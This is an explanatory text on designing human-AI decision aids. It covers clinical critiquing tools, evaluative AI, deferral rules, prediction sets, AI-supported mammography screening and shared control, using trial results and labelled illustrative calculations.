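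A green tick means that the model found no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a safety-critical problem. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing but can still leave the plan unchanged.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box prompting her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

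Penda changed the design several times before it worked well. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking too early produced comments on unfinished work. The green tick was useful because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

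Penda tested the tool by giving access to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The software ran invisibly for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The table shows the results after a one-month introduction. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions.

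| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 14 |

These are useful improvements in real clinics, but the physician raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI. Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, and the notes in the AI group were longer. A clinician who always asks about allergies but writes down the answer only when prompted would appear to have improved. This could explain part of the large drop in history-taking errors. It explains the drop in treatment errors less well, although the raters had only the notes to judge from.

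One way around this is to have the judges examine the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did this with on-site physicians at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model, and the physicians assessed the plans without knowing which had AI assistance. Independent tests of this kind matter for AI Consult too, because OpenAI funded the Penda study and took part in its analysis.

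The study also shows that clinicians who take a green tick to mean "no mistakes" will miss many errors. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the software's final colour for the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. For treatment, the figures were 33.6% and 68.1%. These rates are rough because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. For the choice of tests, the colours did not separate good decisions from bad ones.

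### When clinicians ignored the alerts

At the start of the study, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts, judged most of them to be good, and concluded that clinicians often did not see them or did not act on them. The AI's slow responses were part of the problem, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also coached clinicians, showed them how they compared with colleagues, and asked them to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

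Treatment errors followed the same pattern. They were only 4.3% lower in the AI group during the introductory month, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards. Penda changed the software and the coaching at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. A hospital that copied the software without the coaching might benefit much less.

Two patients died in cases that Penda's safety team reviewed. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. The software generated several red alerts, but the clinician was in the group without AI and could not see them. The other was an infant with a low oxygen level, whose clinician had the tool. The software generated red alerts recommending oxygen, but at that early stage it did not display them reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers found no case in which the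 tool's advice actively caused harm.

### Whether patients benefited

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

A larger research team then ran a randomised trial of AI Consult with more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI-supported care and 2.0% with standard care, again not a significant difference. WEMU reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, also not significant. The two accounts disagree on the direction of the effect, and neither shows that patients did better or worse. Blinded clinicians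 rated the AI group's notes and treatment plans more highly, and the trial found no evidence of harm.

The tool may still be useful despite the lack of a measurable benefit. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, and Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Asking patients how they feel also has problems. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they wanted.

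An effect on survival might be easier to detect in sepsis, since untreated patients often die. But an AI that criticises decisions about sepsis would have to work within minutes, while staff are busy with the patient and may not have written anything down.

### Evidence for and against

A critiquing aid needs a plan to criticise, but sometimes a clinician has only a few possibilities in mind. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different kind of help, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person chooses a hypothesis to explore, and the software supplies evidence for and against it. The software may also help to rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any.

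One way to calculate the evidence is with the *weight of evidence*, which compares how common a finding $e$ is when a hypothesis $h$ is true with how common it is when $h$ is false:

$$w(h:e) = \log_2 \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

The weights are base-2 logarithms, so each positive point doubles the odds of the hypothesis and each negative point halves them. Suppose a clinician wants to know whether a feverish patient has sepsis, and one in five similar patients have it. The odds are then one to four, which gives a starting score of −2. The figures below are invented.

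| Finding | Patients with sepsis who have it | Other patients who have it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised lactate in the blood | 60% | 15% | +2 |
| New prescription for a drug that can cause fever | 10% | 20% | −1 |

If the findings are independent within each group, the weights can be added to the starting score. The total is −1, which means odds of one to two, or a 33% chance of sepsis. Suppose the patient's daughter then says that he never collected the new prescription. The clinician can discard that item, and the chance rises to 50%. The clinician could not have made this correction from a screen that showed only "33%". Evaluative AI could therefore help a pair achieve complementarity by showing where the person's own information fits.

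*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, based on image features that a person can recognise. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people who saw weights of evidence made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong, than people who saw recommendations with explanations. However, they were also slightly more likely to reject the AI's help when it was right.

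*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its software showed evidence only on request, and many participants made little use of it. This is a serious problem for the approach, because letting people choose which evidence to examine also lets them examine very little. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that users may prefer a simple recommendation.

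Fregosi and colleagues have studied a more adversarial design, in which the software presents arguments for competing answers. Reading the best case for meningitis could stop a clinician from settling on sepsis too soon. But the design risks creating false balance, because a language model can write a persuasive case for almost anything. If the evidence strongly favours sepsis, two equally fluent arguments may make the diagnosis look more doubtful than it is.

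*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal approach based on computational argumentation, in which software records which claims support or attack which others and works out how strong each one is in light of the others. A clinician who rejects a claim could then see which conclusions depend on it. Several models with different sources could also contribute arguments about the same patient. The proposal is a research agenda and has not yet been tested with users, but it offers a possible answer to false balance because the software would have to show each argument's strength as well as its content.

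### Help with the steps before a diagnosis

SepsisLab supports an earlier step by ranking the laboratory tests a clinician might order. The results give the clinician new evidence in addition to the software's forecast. If the forecast is wrong, a test result may expose the mistake, whereas explaining the forecast might only make it more convincing.

A ranked list of tests is still a recommendation. SepsisLab selects tests for their value in predicting sepsis, so a clinician who follows its list may never order the test that would reveal a drug reaction. Software that helps with intermediate steps influences the decision earlier, when a bad suggestion may be harder to notice. Designers can reduce this risk if they rank tests by how well they distinguish between plausible diagnoses, including those the clinician adds.

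The sketching version of the flight planner was another aid of this kind, and some pilots who used it never opened the wind display. Supporting a person's reasoning does not ensure that the person considers everything relevant. A critiquing aid could have pointed out the headwind once a pilot had drawn a route.

### Deliberate friction

Deliberate friction makes a task slower or harder at selected points, for example by making a clinician enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing* when they are meant to interrupt quick, automatic thinking and encourage more careful analysis.

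The best-known experiment is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants recruited online decided how to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Three designs required participants to request the advice, wait for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. The reduction was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

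Buying decision aids according to user satisfaction is a problem, because the most popular design may encourage the least checking. But extra steps or delays that users dislike aren't always useful. A clinician may resent a delay because it is pointless, and an emergency team can't wait 30 seconds for advice it needs immediately.

People can also go through the steps that friction adds without thinking harder, as participants in the kidney trial may have done when they gave a first answer before seeing the AI's. Using friction selectively is more promising, as AI Consult does by interrupting only for red alerts. This works only if the software can identify the cases that need more thought, and it gives no protection when the software is confidently wrong.

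### What critiquing costs

Every comment takes some of the clinician's attention. If too many are trivial, clinicians start to dismiss them all, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda's early red alerts went off too often for missing details in the history. Asking for these details was reasonable, but recording them all would have required clinicians to drastically change how they wrote their notes, so Penda raised the threshold for a red alert. Some users still complained. One clinician reported getting a red alert for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down.

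Raising the threshold makes the remaining alerts more credible but leaves more errors unflagged. The yellow bell is a reasonable compromise for problems that can wait, but it depends on clinicians having the time and curiosity to open it.

Critiquing also lengthens the visit. The median time with a clinician was 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the other. At that rate, clinicians avoid about one diagnostic error and 1.3 treatment errors for each extra hour they spend. This seems worthwhile if the errors are serious and there are enough staff. In a crowded clinic, the extra time might cause some patients to leave before anyone sees them. The AI itself cost only about 4 cents per patient in the later trial.

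An AI critic can also be wrong, and in the sepsis-treatment experiment, mistaken warnings discouraged physicians from using good treatments. Physicians may find a false criticism especially hard to ignore if their hospital keeps a record of it, which recreates Woods's double bind.

The most important objection concerns accuracy. An aid that withholds its answer protects people from its mistakes but also deprives them of its correct answers. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy. Suppose that withholding the answer makes people less accurate by $x$ in cases where the AI is right, and more accurate by $y$ in cases where it is wrong. Withholding improves overall accuracy only if

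$$(1-a)\,y > a\,x$$

Withholding an AI's answer might make people 10 percentage points less accurate when the AI is right and 30 points more accurate when it is wrong. In that case, if the AI is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, withholding its answer prevents 90 wrong decisions and causes 70. If it is right in 900, withholding prevents 30 and causes 90. The argument for withholding the answer therefore weakens as models improve, unless people do much better on their own in the cases where the model fails.

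This problem affects critiquing less than evaluative AI, because a specific comment can convey much of what the model found. For example, the alert "check for a heart defect" is close to a diagnosis. A designer can also let clinicians see the model's full answer after they have considered the critique, or immediately when delay is dangerous. Showing the full answer gives up some protection against bad advice, but a clinician who has missed a treatable infection needs to learn what it is in time to treat it.

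## Dividing cases and options between human and AI

With a recommendation aid or a critiquing aid, the person and the software both work on every case. A hospital can also adopt a rule that divides the work between them. Under **deferral**, the AI decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a person, which is a form of traded control. Under **narrowing**, the AI removes some options and the person chooses from the rest, so both still influence the same decision.

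In either arrangement, a rule determines when to trust the AI, so people don't have to make a judgement they often make badly. The results therefore depend on how good the rule is.

### When the AI should pass a case on

Suppose an AI and a clinician could each decide whether a patient has sepsis. For a patient with record $x$, let $r(x)$ be 0 if the AI decides and 1 if it passes the case to the clinician. The aim is to minimise the expected loss of the whole arrangement:

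$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell_{\text{AI}}(x) + r(x)\,\ell_{\text{human}}(x)\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{AI}}$ is the loss from the AI's decision and $\ell_{\text{human}}$ the loss from the clinician's. If every mistake costs 1 and every correct answer costs 0, the ideal rule is to pass a case on when

$$P(\text{human right} \mid x) > P(\text{AI right} \mid x)$$

The AI should pass a case to the clinician if the clinician would do better, even if the AI finds it fairly easy, and keep it if the clinician would do worse, even if the AI finds it difficult. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 patients.

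| Kind of patient | Patients | AI right | Clinician right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward infection | 700 | 96% | 92% | AI |
| Several long-term illnesses | 200 | 75% | 85% | Clinician |
| Very little in the record | 100 | 60% | 80% | Clinician |

The AI alone would be right about 882 patients and the clinician alone about 894. With the ideal rule, they would together be right about 922, more than either alone, which is called complementarity.

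In practice, developers must estimate these percentages from past cases for which they have the record, the human's answer and the truth. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the AI and the rule together. "Pass it on" is one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses, and training rewards it only when the human was right. They proved that a model that fully minimises their training loss follows the ideal rule. Verma and Nalisnick proposed a different version in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022). According to *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024), it better estimates how likely the human is to be right. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the approach to several people, so software could also choose which doctor receives a case.

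Consulting a clinician also takes time, so Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, add a cost $c(x)$ for consulting the human. The AI passes a case on only if the expected gain in accuracy exceeds that cost. Suppose that during a busy night, the hospital counts each consultation as 0.15 of a mistake. The clinician is more accurate than the AI by 10 percentage points for patients with several illnesses and by 20 for those with sparse records, so the AI should now pass on only the cases with sparse records. They designed the method so that a hospital can change the cost without retraining the model.

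### When only hard cases arrive

The rule can fail if its estimate of the clinician's accuracy is wrong. Suppose the figures in the table came from experienced daytime staff, but a junior doctor covers the nights. The junior doctor is right for 70% of the patients with several illnesses and 55% of those with sparse records. The software still passes these patients to the doctor, and the pair gets 867 out of 1,000 right, fewer than the AI alone would. If the estimate is too low instead, the AI keeps cases it should have passed on.

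Even an accurate estimate can become wrong once the rule is in use, because the clinician no longer sees the same mix of patients. In the example, the clinician used to see all 1,000 patients and now sees only the 300 hard ones. If seeing only hard patients lowers the clinician's accuracy by 10 points, the total falls from 922 to 892, slightly worse than if the clinician had seen everyone. Accuracy could also rise, since the clinician has more than three times as long for each patient. A hospital can't tell which will happen from records it collected before the change.

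Clinicians may struggle with the same cases as the AI. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians reading chest X-rays were less accurate on the ones the AI got wrong, even when they saw no AI output.

People's answers also depend on what they see when the AI defers a case to them. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people could do better when they knew the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. A deferral rule therefore has to specify what people see as well as which cases they get.

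In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out that earlier work on deferral ignored how people's beliefs and effort change with the cases they receive. They ran an online experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each one was true. They measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence and used the results to predict the accuracy of five designs. They then tested all five, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy.

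When GPT-4o was confident, people were right less often than the model, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The best design therefore let the AI decide the confident cases and passed the uncertain ones to people. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases, and showing people the AI's estimate for the cases they received made almost no difference.

In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers also estimated results for a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best rule still passed some statements to people, but far fewer, and it was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, and the participants were not specialists. Still, it suggests that deferring to people helps less as models improve, unless people have relevant information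 that the model lacks.

### Removing options

When the AI narrows the options, the person takes part in every case. **Conformal prediction** is one way to decide which options to remove. It turns a model's scores into a set of answers that includes the right one at least as often as the designer requires.

Suppose a hospital wants the set of diagnoses shown to the clinician to include the true one for at least 90% of patients. It takes 99 past patients with known diagnoses and looks up the probability the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as a cut-off. If the cut-off is 15%, the set will include every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a new patient, the model might give 55% to sepsis, 25% to a drug reaction, 12% to meningitis and 8% to a stroke. The clinician would then choose between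 sepsis and a drug reaction.

In symbols, with $X$ for the patient's record, $Y$ for the true diagnosis, $C(X)$ for the set and $\alpha$ for the share of misses the hospital will tolerate (here 10%), the guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when the hospital adds them to the ranking. The patient therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the top 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This works even with a poor model, but the sets will be too long to be useful.

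The guarantee is an average over patients. The sets could contain the true diagnosis for 95% of 900 ordinary patients and only 45% of 100 complicated ones, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The guarantee fails if new patients differ from the old ones, for example because a new infection is spreading.

If people must choose from the set, they can be right only when it contains the correct answer. A hospital could make the sets longer so that they leave out the correct diagnosis less often, but people would then have more wrong answers to choose from. In this invented example, sets of intermediate length work best.

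| Set contains the right answer | Person picks it when it is there | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 99% | 82% | 81% |

In 2023 and 2024, Straitouri, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues published studies of prediction sets for classification tasks. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts in those studies who had to choose from a prediction set were more accurate than either experts working alone or the classifier alone. The experts did not need to know when the classifier was reliable.

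### The wildfire game

Many professional decisions come in sequences, in which each choice affects the next. The 2025 study tested narrowing on such a task, a game in which players fight a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may spread from the others to nearby healthy tiles. A burning tile left alone burns out after three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles at the end.

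An AI trained on the game rates every burning tile, and the software greys out those rated too far below the best. A number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 sets the cutoff. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the player can choose any burning tile, and close to 0 the player can choose only the one the AI rates highest. The researchers developed an algorithm that looks for the best $\varepsilon$ by trying different values and concentrating on the promising ones. The method doesn't use conformal prediction and doesn't guarantee that the best move is available.

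The study's 1,600 participants each played ten games. At the best setting, where $\varepsilon$ was about 0.1, they lost 29.65% fewer tiles to fire than people playing without help and 2.31% fewer than the AI alone. People usually worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them, but here they improved them slightly.

The improvement over the AI is small, and a figure for the best of many settings tends to overstate the gain a little. But several settings beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. The researchers acknowledge that this was one toy game, and that high-stakes uses would need extra protection for safety and fairness. The AI could also see the whole state of the fire. A clinician who knows something the software doesn't might contribute more than these players did, or might know that the software has removed the right option.

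### How much authority is left

A person who must choose from the set decides among its options, but the software has already ruled out all the others. The software has therefore made the decision if the set has only one option, and the person decides alone if it contains every option. Narrowing can work like a graded form of deferral, in which the person has more authority when the AI is less sure.

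On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a system that narrows the alternatives to a few is at level 3, near the human end. The scale doesn't distinguish between a list the person may ignore and one they must choose from, although this greatly affects how much authority the person has. If the software in the sepsis-treatment experiment had removed the good treatments it wrongly warned against, even the physicians who recognized that the warnings were wrong could not have chosen those treatments.

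Compulsory narrowing also creates a severe form of Woods's double bind. With a 90% guarantee, the true diagnosis may be missing from the options for up to one patient in ten. A clinician who recognises the missing diagnosis can't choose it, but may still be answerable for the outcome.

A hospital could let clinicians choose a diagnosis outside the set, but they would then have to judge when to trust the software, which narrowing the options was meant to avoid. As with other overrides, this would do more harm than good if clinicians abandoned correct choices more often than they found a missing diagnosis. A hospital might therefore allow it only when the clinician can name information the software did not have, such as a relative's account of what the patient swallowed. Some exception seems necessary in medicine, because the guarantee does not help a patient whose diagnosis is missing from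 the set.

### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

The largest randomised test of dividing cases by risk is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which enrolled almost 106,000 women in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, but it takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

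In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software called Transpara gave the mammograms of half of the women a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score from 1 to 9, and two radiologists read each one with a score of 10. The other half of the women had standard double reading without AI.

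The AI decided how many people would look at a mammogram, but a radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. The radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images once without marks, then again with suspicious areas marked. The researchers instructed them to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

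Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to make use of the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to require stronger evidence before recalling a low-risk woman and to accept weaker evidence for a high-risk one, which should reduce both false alarms and missed cancers. In signal detection terms, the score moves the radiologist's response threshold.

An early analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group shows how well the scores separated the cases.

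| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

About 7% of the women had a score of 10, and they had 85% of the cancers that screening found. Among women with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms for every cancer. If the AI had cleared these women by itself, it would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings but missed up to six cancers. MASAI did not test this, and missing those cancers might be acceptable only if radiologists used the time saved to find more cancers elsewhere.

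*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening.

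| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening, radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that interval cancers were about 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly met its goal of ruling out an increase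 of 20% or more.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them exposed women to unnecessary treatment. Somewhat reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. But if some of the extra cancers were harmless, the measured improvement in sensitivity is larger than the true one.

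The trial also can't separate the effect of dividing the cases from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. Dividing the cases clearly saved work, but the scores and marks probably account for the extra cancers found, because having one reader instead of two would not by itself find more. MASAI is therefore evidence for a mixture of traded and shared control.

Most of the radiologists were experienced, and the trial used one hospital's readers, one type of mammography machine and one AI system. A study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, also found more cancers with AI support, 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7. Radiologists there chose when to use the AI, so the comparison is less reliable. A larger trial has begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women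 over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### The argument for separate roles

In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued that radiologists and AI should usually do different work instead of judging the same image together. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Rajpurkar on the problem: "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves."

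The editorial proposes three ways to separate the roles. The AI can go first, for instance by summarising a patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan. The radiologist can go first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or the hospital can allocate cases, with the AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and both working on the rest. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favoured allocating cases. A hospital can also vary the arrangement. It might let the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and have the doctor go first when teaching trainees.

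Their argument rests partly on experiments in which joint judgement worked badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues tested professional radiologists with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's background did.

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, a mistake Rajpurkar calls automation neglect. They also mistakenly treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best design gives most cases to either a human or the AI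 alone, and few to a human with AI help.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which Rajpurkar described a randomised study of 227 radiologists, apparently the same project. The AI ranked chest X-rays by risk better than 78% of the radiologists did, but its advice did not make them more accurate on average. The advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

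This is a strong argument against showing everyone the AI's answer in every case. Dividing the work can beat joint judgement even when the person and the AI have different information, because people may lose more by combining the information badly than they gain from having more of it. The online fact-checking experiment also supports this. But the conclusion depends on people continuing to combine information badly, and feedback on disagreements might teach them to do it better. The editorial also proposes a framework but reports no new trial. Radiology Today discloses that Rajpurkar co-founded a company that makes AI for radiology, and the company would benefit if hospitals let AI read some scans alone.

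### Designing and monitoring the division

Cognitive systems engineering suggests that separating the roles does not make the human and the AI independent, because the rule for dividing the work determines what each sees and what each relies on the other to catch. Somebody has to design that rule and keep checking that it still works. Researchers have given this little attention. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, reports that most studies test algorithms in isolation rather than how they interact with radiologists.

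A software update can change how cases are divided without anyone deciding to change it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared a newer version of Transpara with the one used in MASAI. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. This is an improvement because two radiologists would read more of the mammograms that show cancer. But the share of those cancers that go to a single reader would roughly halve, from 12.9% to 6.5%, so radiologists reading alone would see cancer even less often and might become less alert to it.

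The way people respond to an AI can also change over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun to check less carefully. We can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. Either way, a deferral rule based on their behavior in the first year would have been out of date by the second. Lång and colleagues likewise warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over time, and they call for continuous monitoring of its performance.

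Monitoring is difficult where mistakes are rare. Suppose a screening programme let the AI clear the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists checked a random 2% of them. They would read about 609 mammograms and, at the rate in MASAI, expect to find 0.12 cancers. Even if the AI began to miss five times as many, the check would usually find none. The programme would do better to trace every interval cancer back to the AI's score and the number of people who read the mammogram, but that evidence can take two years to arrive. In the meantime, it could test each new version of the software on stored mammograms with known outcomes before using it to divide the work.

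## Sharing control of a process in real time

Air traffic, railways and power grids keep changing while their operators think, whereas a mammogram stays the same while a radiologist studies it. Controllers normally keep aircraft five nautical miles apart, and two airliners flying towards each other at cruising speed cover that distance in less than 20 seconds.

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) compared how operators make decisions in these three industries and found strong similarities. Operators choose from a very large number of possible actions, rely on uncertain forecasts, and must act before a deadline. When a power line is about to overload, for example, a grid engineer can reroute the power, change what generators produce, limit consumption or draw on batteries. The engineer usually works out the options by hand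 and tests them in a simulator. On a busy railway, holding one train can delay others across the network.

Advice that an operator can only accept or reject is poorly suited to controlling a process in real time. By the time the operator has checked a proposal, the situation it was based on may have changed. If the operator rejects it, there is less time left to act, and some of the other options may no longer be available. The software may also be carrying out earlier decisions of its own, so the operator has to keep track of the software as well as the traffic or the grid.

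The conventional design is more reasonable when the work is slower. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) that people who balance air traffic up to seven days ahead have ample time to review a recommendation.

### Sharing a steering wheel

Engineers have studied real-time sharing most closely in physical tasks such as driving. In **haptic shared control**, the driver and the software both exert force on the same steering wheel. The software calculates the angle it would choose, and a motor pushes the wheel towards it. In a simple version, the motor's turning force is

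$$T = K(\theta_{\text{AI}} - \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the wheel's current angle, $\theta_{\text{AI}}$ is the angle the software would choose, and $K$ is the stiffness, which determines how much authority the software has. Suppose the two angles are 20 degrees apart. With a stiffness of 0.1 newton-metres per degree, the driver feels a push of 2 newton-metres, which is easy to resist. With a stiffness of 1, the push is 20 newton-metres, and resisting it takes real effort.

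Another design combines the driver's and the software's inputs electronically, after the driver has turned the wheel. The driver can't feel what the software is doing and has to infer it by watching how the car moves. *Shared Control*, a guest lecture (Abbink, 2014), puts the delay in this visual feedback at more than 200 milliseconds. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) recommends continuous feedback, smooth shifts of authority and intuitive communication, with the driver keeping the final say.

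Blending does not carry over to most decisions. Suppose software would turn an aircraft 20 degrees right to avoid another, and the controller would turn it 20 degrees left. Either turn would work, but averaging them would keep the aircraft flying straight into the conflict. Averaging makes sense for a quantity, such as a dose of fluid, but not for a choice between two routes.

The information a driver gets through the wheel when sharing the steering with software is a useful model for decision aids. While the car is still turning, the driver can tell what the software is about to do, feel how strongly it is pushing, and correct it without switching it off. *Shared control is the sharp end of cooperation* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2016) places this kind of physical sharing within a wider framework of cooperation between people and machines. A decision aid has to provide similar information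 on a screen or by voice, which takes more of the operator's attention than a push on the hands.

### What coordination requires

In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) drew on how people work together. They argued that team members must agree to cooperate, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. In agreeing to cooperate, members also agree to warn the others before dropping out.

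Common ground takes effort to maintain. At an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. Everyone had access to the same information, but the brigade commander could not tell whether a particular staff member had noticed the event, so he phoned to check.

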